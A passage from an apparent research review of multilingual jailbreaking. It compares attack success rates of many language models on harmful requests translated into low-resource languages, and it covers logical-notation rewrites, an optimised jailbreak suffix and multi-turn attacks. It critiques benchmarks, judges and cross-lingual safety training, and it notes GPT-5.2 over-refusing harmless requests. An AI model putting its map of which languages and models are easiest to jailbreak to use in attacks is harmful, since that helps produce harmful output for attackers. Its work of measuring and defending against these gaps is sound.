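| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

The gap had almost closed for the two commercial models but remained wide for the open ones. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's rate in Bengali was 0.77%, compared with GPT-4's 13.27% two years earlier. Different judges scored the two models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

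Atil and colleagues then applied two jailbreaks from earlier research. One restates a request in logical notation, and the other surrounds it with a fixed text optimised for GPT-4o. Atil and colleagues conclude that models are safer with plain requests in high-resource languages but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, perhaps because they interpret unusual input better in those languages.

The results for logical notation mostly support this. On HarmBench, all four open models gave harmful answers more often in English than in any of the three low-resource languages. Qwen2.5 7B's rate was 80% in English and 12% in Swahili.

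The fixed text often had the opposite effect. With it, GPT-4o's rate was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali, Claude Sonnet 4's was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 47.5% in English and 87.5% in Bengali. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to these jailbreaks, but neither generalisation holds across all the models. Incoherent answers also count as not harmful here, so they may explain some of the low rates in Swahili and Telugu.

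The defences also worked unevenly. An added instruction telling the model to check its own answer reduced GPT-4o's harmful answers to requests in logical notation by 67% in English and 83% in Telugu. When Qwen2.5 7B was given plain requests, the same instruction reduced harmful answers by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled them in English, perhaps because such a small model follows complicated instructions poorly.

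The other defence is a small classifier that flags harmful or incoherent answers. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.89 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms) on new answers from the same model. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best score was only 0.68.

### African languages in 2026

Recent tests on African languages have given very different results. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported one of the largest gaps in March. The study sent Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, 14 requests in each of four languages of Nigeria and compared its refusals with those for English versions. It introduced a measure of lost refusals called refusal centroid drift (RCD):

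$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

where *R*<sub>L</sub> is the refusal rate in language *L*. An RCD of 0.5 means that the model refuses half as often as in English. The name alludes to a model's internal activations, but the calculation uses only refusal rates. The published values do not follow the formula, because they are simply 0.90 minus the refusal rate:

| Language | Refusal rate | Published RCD | RCD by the formula |
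|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The design is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The English requests were direct, but those in the other languages had a cultural framing, such as historical research or folklore, so the test cannot separate the effects of language and framing. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "not able to", which would miss a longer refusal in Hausa. With 14 requests per language, one answer shifts the rate by 7 percentage points, more than the difference between Hausa and Igala.

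*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and most were already old by then. They translated the harmful requests in MultiJail with Google Translate, kept the 47 that were almost unchanged when translated back into English, and judged the responses by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 answered harmful requests more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

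All seven models gave harmful answers least often in English, but the overall link with language was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). The study used so few requests that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Marx and Dunaiski compare these low rates with a 2023 result for Swahili requests that included the jailbreak text, so the steep fall they describe doesn't show that models have improved. Deng and colleagues found a rate of 83.49% in that deliberate condition and 7.94% for plain Swahili requests.

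Conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages succeeded much more often. Success rates for 55 such conversations, tested using machine translation, ranged across the models from 52.7% to 83.6% in English, 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Rates were lower in Zulu and Xhosa, where the models also produced more nonsense.

Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and held the conversations themselves with three of the models, which raised the average from 59.8% to 75.8%. Much of the improvement probably came from adapting each message to the model's last answer, though Marx and Dunaiski attribute it to better translation. English needed no translation, yet its rate also rose, from 72.7% to 88.1%, a larger gain than in Zulu, Xhosa or Swahili.

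*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is the most informative of the recent tests. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English set. GPT-4.1 then classified the models' replies as harmful answers, refusals or deflections, which are off-target replies that neither help nor refuse.

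The gap now depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's attack success rate was 1% in English and averaged 2.9% over the seven African languages. Claude Opus 4.8's rates were 2% and 4.4%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 2% in English, but averaged 32% in the African languages and reached 58% in Yoruba. DeepSeek-3.2, an open model, gave no harmful answers in English but averaged 19% in the African languages.

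Akinode and colleagues also adapted the requests to African settings and wrote 343 new ones. Across all three sets, 16 models averaged 15.8% harmful answers in English and only slightly more, 17.2%, in six of the African languages. But refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, mostly replaced by deflections, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Counting only harmful answers would have missed most of this drop in refusals.

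Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests built only from translations underestimate the risk, because requests with local names and institutions drew more harmful answers. The effect also appeared in English. Adapting the requests raised GPT-5.2's average rate of harmful answers from 2.9% to 11.4% in the African languages and from 1% to 7% in English. On the 343 new requests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers more often in English (19.8%) than in any of the seven African languages.

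JailbreakBench also has 100 harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these in English and an average of 59% in six African languages. Its low attack success rate thus comes with a lot of over-refusal, and it refuses both harmful and harmless requests less often in African languages.

The automated judge, GPT-4.1, is a serious weakness of this and similar tests. Three native speakers per language labelled 1,500 answers from five models, and GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority label in only 65% of cases, from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. The native speakers marked 34% of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers as harmful, while GPT-4.1 had marked between 4.0% and 9.6%, depending on the set of requests. The 50 requests in the human check may have been harder than average, but the low rates reported for recent models are probably still underestimates.

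### What developers and public institutes test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety results, includes single-turn tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Overall, 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between the seven languages. None of the seven is a low-resource language by the web-share thresholds of Deng and colleagues.

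Anthropic reports high rates of harmless answers for Claude Opus 5 as well. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A failure in one language is easy to miss in overall results like these. If 5% of a test's requests were in Yoruba and the model gave harmful answers to half of them, those answers would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful answers.

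Public AI safety institutes have tested a somewhat wider range of languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Another model judged the answers first, but the published rates use the human annotators' judgments wherever the two disagreed.

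The institutes counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. The acceptable share exceeded 80% for one model and 60% for the other, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions. A search for refusal phrases could wrongly count these answers as refusals.

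This gap is smaller than many in the academic studies, but the measures differ because the institutes included some benign requests and counted irrelevant answers as unacceptable. Vij and colleagues also note that most results come from a single run and a small pool of annotators.

Neither Anthropic's seven languages nor the institutes' ten include Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu, Khmer, Burmese, Thai, Bengali or Tajik. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language on either list, and Akinode and colleagues found some of the smallest gaps in Swahili.

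### Comparable rates

The table below includes only attack success rates for plain, single-message translations, calculated over all requests. It excludes the refusal rates from LSR, the institutes' acceptability rates and the compliance rates that Ivanova found for Tajik and Bashkir. The 2023 figures come from Yong and colleagues, except the Swahili figure, which comes from Deng and colleagues. Atil and colleagues measured the 2025 figures on HarmBench, and Akinode and colleagues measured the 2026 figures on the translated JailbreakBench requests. Because the requests and judges differ, each rate is best compared with the same model's rate in English.

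| Language | Script | Model | Year | Rate | Rate in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Latin | GPT-4 | 2023 | 53.1% | 1.0% |
| Hmong | Latin | GPT-4 | 2023 | 28.9% | 1.0% |
| Bengali | Bengali | GPT-4 | 2023 | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Thai | Thai | GPT-4 | 2023 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | GPT-4 | 2023 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Bengali | Bengali | GPT-4o | 2025 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Telugu | Telugu | GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
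| Telugu | Telugu | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | 49.5% | 13.5% |
| Swahili | Latin | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | 33.0% | 13.5% |
| Swahili | Latin | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Hausa | Latin | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Yoruba | Latin | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | DeepSeek-3.2 | 2026 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Hausa | Latin | DeepSeek-3.2 | 2026 | 14.0% | 0.0% |
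| Amharic | Ethiopic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Hausa | Latin | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 34.0% | 2.0% |
| Yoruba | Latin | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 58.0% | 2.0% |

The highest rates are in Zulu and Yoruba, which both use the Latin alphabet, so refusals can fail even without an unfamiliar script. Amharic and Hausa allow a closer comparison because their measured web shares are equal. Of the nine models for which Akinode and colleagues give separate rates, six had a higher attack success rate in Hausa and three in Amharic. If deflections are included, five models did worse in Hausa and four in Amharic.

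The human labels show a different result. On the 50 requests that native speakers checked, 63.2% of the answers in Amharic were deflections, compared with 9.6% in Hausa. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Ethiopic script, which tokenizers split into many tokens, makes the requests harder for models to understand.

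## Telling failed refusals from failed translation

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but not why its other answers were harmless. In a translation test, the translation may lose what made the request harmful, the model may misread the request, the answer may be gibberish, or the judge may misread the answer. All four errors are more likely in low-resource languages, so they can hide a gap in refusals or make one appear where none exists.

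### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose a researcher translates 100 harmful requests into a low-resource language and sends them to a model. An automated judge labels the answers, and native speakers then check the translations and the labels. In this invented example, they find:

| What happened | Answers |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 40 |
| The model gave a harmful answer, and the judge labelled it harmful | 18 |
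| The model gave a harmful answer, but the judge labelled it safe | 6 |
| The translation had lost the harm, and the model gave a harmless answer | 12 |
| The model misread the request and replied off-topic | 14 |
| The model produced gibberish | 10 |

The rate depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, by the judge's labels | 18/100 | 18% |
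| Attack success rate, by the native speakers' labels | 24/100 | 24% |
| Compliance rate | 60/100 | 60% |
| Harmful share of relevant answers, by the judge's labels | 18/76 | 24% |
| Harmful share of relevant answers to requests that kept their harm, by the native speakers' labels | 24/64 | 38% |

The native speakers' 24% is the rate an attacker would get. The 38% is the most expensive to obtain, but it is a better measure of whether refusals carry over because it covers only requests that were still harmful after translation and that the model engaged with.

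Real results can diverge as much depending on how invalid answers are counted. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports two judges' labels for the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to the MultiJail requests. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 88 answers safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% of all answers, 59% if invalid answers are excluded, and 72% if they are counted as failures to refuse. English had no invalid answers, so its rate is 3% under every rule. The gap between the two languages therefore ranges from 39 to 69 percentage points. The second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled almost the same number of Swahili answers unsafe (133) but only 71 invalid.

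Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting relevance as a separate rate. GPT-4 gave relevant answers to about 80% of their requests in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones.

### Errors in translation, comprehension and judging

Researchers often check translations with an automatic quality score. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 out of 1 for translations of 199 harmful requests into five Indian languages, with little variation between the languages. But the score measures accuracy and fluency, not whether a request is still harmful. A translation can be fluent and nearly complete yet lose the one slang word that made the request harmful. The researchers therefore also asked native speakers to check a small sample.

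A language model can check directly whether a prompt has lost its harmful intent, though it makes mistakes too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used such a check, which removed 270 prompts for losing their original intent but also rejected 24 unchanged English prompts about copyright.

A model can appear safe because it did not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, using human labels for both comprehension and harm. Most models refused less and gave more harmful answers than they did in English. Where comprehension was low, much of the apparent safety came from models failing to engage with the request.

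Requests with elaborate wording make this worse. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in framings such as role-play. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate was 41.1 percentage points higher in Bengali than in English. When the model answered outside English, its answers averaged 55 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 73 in English. A judge found that 99.7% of the translations kept the original intent, so the likelier explanation is that the model followed the long framings less well.

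Limits on answer length add a bias that depends on the tokenizer. The same study capped answers at 768 tokens, and answers in languages with a high token premium reach that limit with less content. A truncated answer usually looks less specific and therefore less harmful, which lowers the measured rate of harmful answers for heavily split scripts.

The judge is usually a language model as well. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes evaluations whose developers had validated the judge only in English or not at all. Translating the answers before judging them can change the result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 46.6% of 163 answers to Igbo requests as harmful in the original and 57.1% in translation, and 45 answers changed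 label. Atil and colleagues left answers untranslated because judging was more accurate that way in their preliminary tests. Without native speakers' labels, it is hard to tell which practice is better for Igbo.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They sent the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations of model and setting. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and they reduced the scores to safe or unsafe.

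They analysed the results with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the configuration takes the place of the pupil, the request is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that configuration *j* answers request *i* safely in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

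where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the configuration's ability and the second is the difficulty it faces.

| Term | Meaning | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| θ<sub>j</sub> | Robustness of the configuration | A general tendency to answer safely |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | Change in that robustness in one language | Safety training that works better or worse in that language for this configuration |
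| β<sub>i</sub> | Hardness of the request in English | Wording or a topic that gets past refusals generally |
| γ<sub>L</sub> | Difficulty of the language | Anything that shifts all requests and configurations in that language |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | Gap specific to one request in one language | Mistranslation, or an idea that carries over badly |
| α<sub>i</sub> | Discrimination of the request | How sharply the request separates robust configurations from weak ones |

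In English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero. For a configuration with θ = 2 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Javanese has γ = 0.5 and the configuration has δ = −0.2 there, the probability falls to σ(1.3), or 79%. If the Javanese translation is also faulty, with τ = 2, the probability drops to σ(−0.7), or 33%.

The data alone cannot determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ for Javanese and subtracting 1 from τ for every Javanese request would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical prior that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero. In simulations, this selection method worked well when some requests were harder outside English and others were easier, but it did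 worse than chance when half were harder and none were easier.

The terms show where a failure occurs but not what caused it. If the judge were too lenient with all Swahili answers, γ would absorb the error and Swahili would look like an easier language. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the translations, the judge and the models' comprehension separately.

### Models that were least safe in English

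Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers more often in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's four Grok models, all four configurations of one DeepSeek model, and two of the five Claude configurations. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so this count overstates how widespread the pattern is. With one configuration per model, the count is 6 of 16. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict.

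A model could seem safer in Javanese simply because it did not understand the requests. GPT-4.1-mini therefore looked for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, and Zhang and colleagues recalculated the attack success rates without those answers and without requests that the service had blocked:

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Rate before correction | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
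| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The check catches incomprehension only when it is evident in the answer. If a model recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest, the check would class the refusal as genuine. Still, incomprehension would have to be several times more common than measured to reverse the order. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English but short refusals in the low-resource languages.

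Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter*, and again found that some configurations (22 of 53) were least safe in English. Eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail, while eight Grok configurations no longer showed it. Whether a model does worst in English therefore depends partly on the requests. Both test sets were first written in English, so some requests may work best in their original language. Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation because such an effect should appear in every developer's models alike, but they cannot explain the mechanism.

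The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed fairly well with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 300 answers, using native speakers' evaluations for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and Google Translate for other languages they could not read. Their labels matched the judge's on 93.2% and 96.6% of the answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 in English but only 0.73 in Bengali and 0.74 in Javanese, with 30 answers per language. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o-mini's measured attack success rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, a large change for a model with so few harmful answers.

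GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the dataset's 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, but the scoring still counts a refusal of these requests as safe.

### How much translation quality explains

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so quality accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found serious errors in 40 and notable problems in another 66. The correlation between their ratings and τ was even weaker, at −0.01.

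Bad translations matter much more among the extreme cases. The average τ was 0.58 for translations that native speakers rated as poor or unintelligible and 0.13 for those they rated as good or excellent. Six of the 50 largest gaps came from severe mistranslations, compared with two expected by chance. In one Bengali request, a slang term for starting a car without its key became "warm a car". Only 43% of the models' answers to it counted as safe, but a model has no reason to refuse a question about warming a car. The same English request accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps in the study, each in a different language.

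Mistranslation can therefore inflate an attack success rate as well as lower it. It had little effect on average in MultiJail, where most translations are good. This is only weak evidence that it matters little in tests that rely on machine translation into languages such as Hmong or Tigrinya, where errors are probably much more common.

Native speakers examined 30 of the other requests with extreme gaps, all with perfect translations, and found that 12 involved an idea foreign to the language's speakers or a shift in how threatening the request sounded. Requests about theft and weapons tended to have larger gaps than those about abstract harms such as discrimination. Excluding the 40 requests used to fix the scale, τ was larger than the language's overall shift for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

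Zhang and colleagues also held out all the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. The predictions reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the τ terms did not improve them. A model's general robustness and a request's general hardness therefore predict much of how the model behaves in a language left out of the analysis. This is good evidence that refusal behaviour partly carries over from one language to another, at least for these ten languages and commercial models.

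### Requests answered safely in English

A simpler control is to discard the requests that a model already answers harmfully in English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, applied it to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The remaining requests give a bypass rate:

$$B_L = \frac{\text{requests answered safely in English but harmfully in } L}{\text{requests answered safely in English}}$$

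In the invented example, suppose the model answered 5 of the 100 requests harmfully in English and that these 5 are among the 24 it answered harmfully in translation. The bypass rate by the native speakers' labels is then 19/95, or 20%.

Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone also found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that this pattern was broadly similar across models.

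A bypass rate is never negative, so it cannot show that a model is less safe in English. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 requests harmfully in English and 20 in Bengali, with 12 requests in both groups. The other 8 Bengali failures are among the 70 requests it did not answer harmfully in English, so the bypass rate is 8/70, or 11%, even though the model is safer in Bengali overall. The high rates Migone found are therefore compatible with the English results for Grok.

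Chance also contributes to the bypass rate. If a model's answers to the same request vary, running the English test twice would produce a bypass rate above zero. On average, that rate cannot exceed the model's ordinary attack success rate in English. For a model that rarely gives harmful answers in English, chance could therefore explain only a small part of a bypass rate of 20% or more.

The model rankings were unreliable. Migone compared three ways of conditioning on English safety that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same. In an invented example, Model A answers 90 requests safely in English and fails on 27 of them in translation (30%), while Model B answers 60 safely and fails on 15 (25%), so Model B looks safer. But on the 50 requests that both answer safely in English, Model A fails on 8 (16%) and Model B on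 12 (24%), which reverses the ranking.

Degenerate translations also confounded the shared ordering of languages. These are translations where the program's output breaks down, for example by repeating a phrase endlessly. If this happens more often in some language families, all the models may show a similar pattern because they received the same broken text. The differences between models in this pattern were statistically significant and survived all of Migone's controls. Faulty translations alone do not easily explain these differences, since every model received the same translations.

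The study is connected to Welo Data, a division of the translation firm Welocalize that supplies data for training AI and stands to gain if developers worry about safety in many languages. In a release about its own research on the subject, Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone would present at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference. The company had already published an earlier version of the study, and Welo Data (2025) announced that safety degraded most in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families and called the gap systematic. Migone's later paper is more cautious, because degenerate translations confound the results and weaken the evidence for that ordering of families.

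### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that a refusal in English does not guarantee a refusal in translation. It holds under both Migone's conditioning and the checks by Zhang and colleagues, and much cruder tests also support it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. A small automated classifier labeled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels, so the direction of the difference is more credible than the exact rate of 9.3%.

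Grok and DeepSeek are not always safest in English, but the GPT models and many of the open models in earlier tests do tend to be less safe in languages with fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues tested no open models that people usually run themselves, such as Llama or Qwen, and their only low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Their results cannot rule out large safety gaps in smaller languages.

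Rankings are much less reliable. Neither study supports a fixed order of languages from safest to most dangerous, and Migone's results are a reason not to rank models whose bypass rates are close together. Larger differences, such as the one Akinode and colleagues found between English and Yoruba for Claude Haiku 4.5, are harder to dismiss.

These errors also complicate any comparison between fertility and refusals. In languages that tokenizers split heavily, machine translation is often poorer, models often understand less, and judges are often less reliable. A fixed token limit also cuts answers in these languages shorter. These problems could raise or lower the measured correlation between fertility and attack success rate, apart from any effect that splitting has on refusals.

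## How far safety training carries over between languages

Researchers can measure transfer most directly by choosing the language of the safety data and testing the model in other languages. Such experiments have produced very different results. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety data barely reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo, even though the data included examples in those languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used fewer than 3,000 examples, all in English, to cut a model's attack success rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%.

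### Equal safety data in ten languages

Shen and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety fine-tuning. They machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, into nine other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba (a language of Kenya), Halh Mongolian and Urdu. They trained the model on all ten with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, and tested it after each stage on translated harmful requests. For comparison, they also tested Meta's own Llama 2 chat model.

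The harmful rate below is the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
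| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, and the gap appeared only during safety training. Shen and colleagues ruled out an imbalance in the safety data because every language had the same examples. They concluded that the bottleneck was pre-training, which included too little text in the low-resource languages for the model to learn much from the safety examples.

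The reward model was also less accurate in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. RLHF that relies on such scores can do little to improve refusals in a language like Igbo. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one language at a time. Training on a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language helped in neither group.

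Pre-training is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The training data was all machine-translated, and bad translations into Kamba or Igbo would also reduce a reward model to chance accuracy. Shen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with a version of Llama 2 that had further multilingual pre-training. After the same safety training, its rate of harmful responses was 2.4 percentage points lower in both language groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

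Faruna credits Deng and colleagues with finding that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Those figures come from Shen and colleagues' results here, for Meta's chat model, and they are percentage points. The rates in the table give drops of 41.8 and 23.4 points. The drops that Shen and colleagues print for high-resource languages are all 3 points too large, apparently because they subtracted from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%.

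Judged by attack success rate, Meta's chat model would look safer in Hausa and the other low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, although it refused a smaller share of the low-resource requests it engaged with. Its harmful answers amounted to roughly 21% of all requests in low-resource languages, compared with about 32% in high-resource languages, because it gave relevant answers to only 36.8% of the low-resource requests.

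### English preference data in other tasks

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found much better transfer for a related task, reducing toxic text such as insults and obscenities in models' continuations of provocative sentences. They used DPO to train six base models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then tested the models in 17 languages.

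Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every test prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. In the other five models, it was between 45.6% and 64.2% before training and between 6.3% and 23.2% after. The four largest models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of these models' parameters.

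The 17 languages included Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Indonesian, Hindi, Czech and several from western Europe. None was low-resource, because the classifier did not support such languages. Reducing toxicity also probably transfers more easily than refusal. A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words and themes, and Li and colleagues found that English training suppressed internal components that promote such words in many languages at once. Refusal requires a model to recognise what a request is for and then give a different kind of answer.

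Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, studied preference training for general answer quality. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with pre-training and instruction tuning in 23 languages, and used about 50,000 prompts either in English alone or spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with online RLHF, which uses new answers that the model writes during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya in the languages that the preference data had left out:

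| Preference data | Method | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English | Online RLHF | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | Online RLHF | 54.9% | 35.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. English-only DPO won by such a small margin that the training may have changed nothing, while online training on five languages clearly helped. The total number of prompts was the same, so that improvement came from the variety of languages.

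Online RLHF worked for Dang and colleagues but failed for Shen and colleagues, and the reward models may explain the difference. Dang and colleagues' reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages, almost the same as in English, and its agreement was not near chance in any group of languages.

Neither experiment shows that refusals transfer to low-resource languages. Dang and colleagues did not measure refusals, and their "unseen" languages were missing only from the preference data, since Aya already covered all 23 languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) objects that such evidence comes mostly from literal translations and languages with moderate to high resources. It argues that transfer breaks down in very low-resource African languages when requests use local expressions for the harm.

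### Refusal training in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusals directly with RefusEU, a dataset covering English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Language models wrote harmful questions in each language, and each training question comes with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. Each language has 2,889 such pairs for training and 1,400 questions for testing.

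The researchers applied DPO to versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose internals other developers had edited to remove refusals. Two classifiers labeled the answers, and GPT-4o-mini resolved disagreements. The table gives average attack success rates for the six western European languages and the six central European and Baltic ones.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, western | 8B, central and Baltic | 70B, western | 70B, central and Baltic |
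|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six western languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

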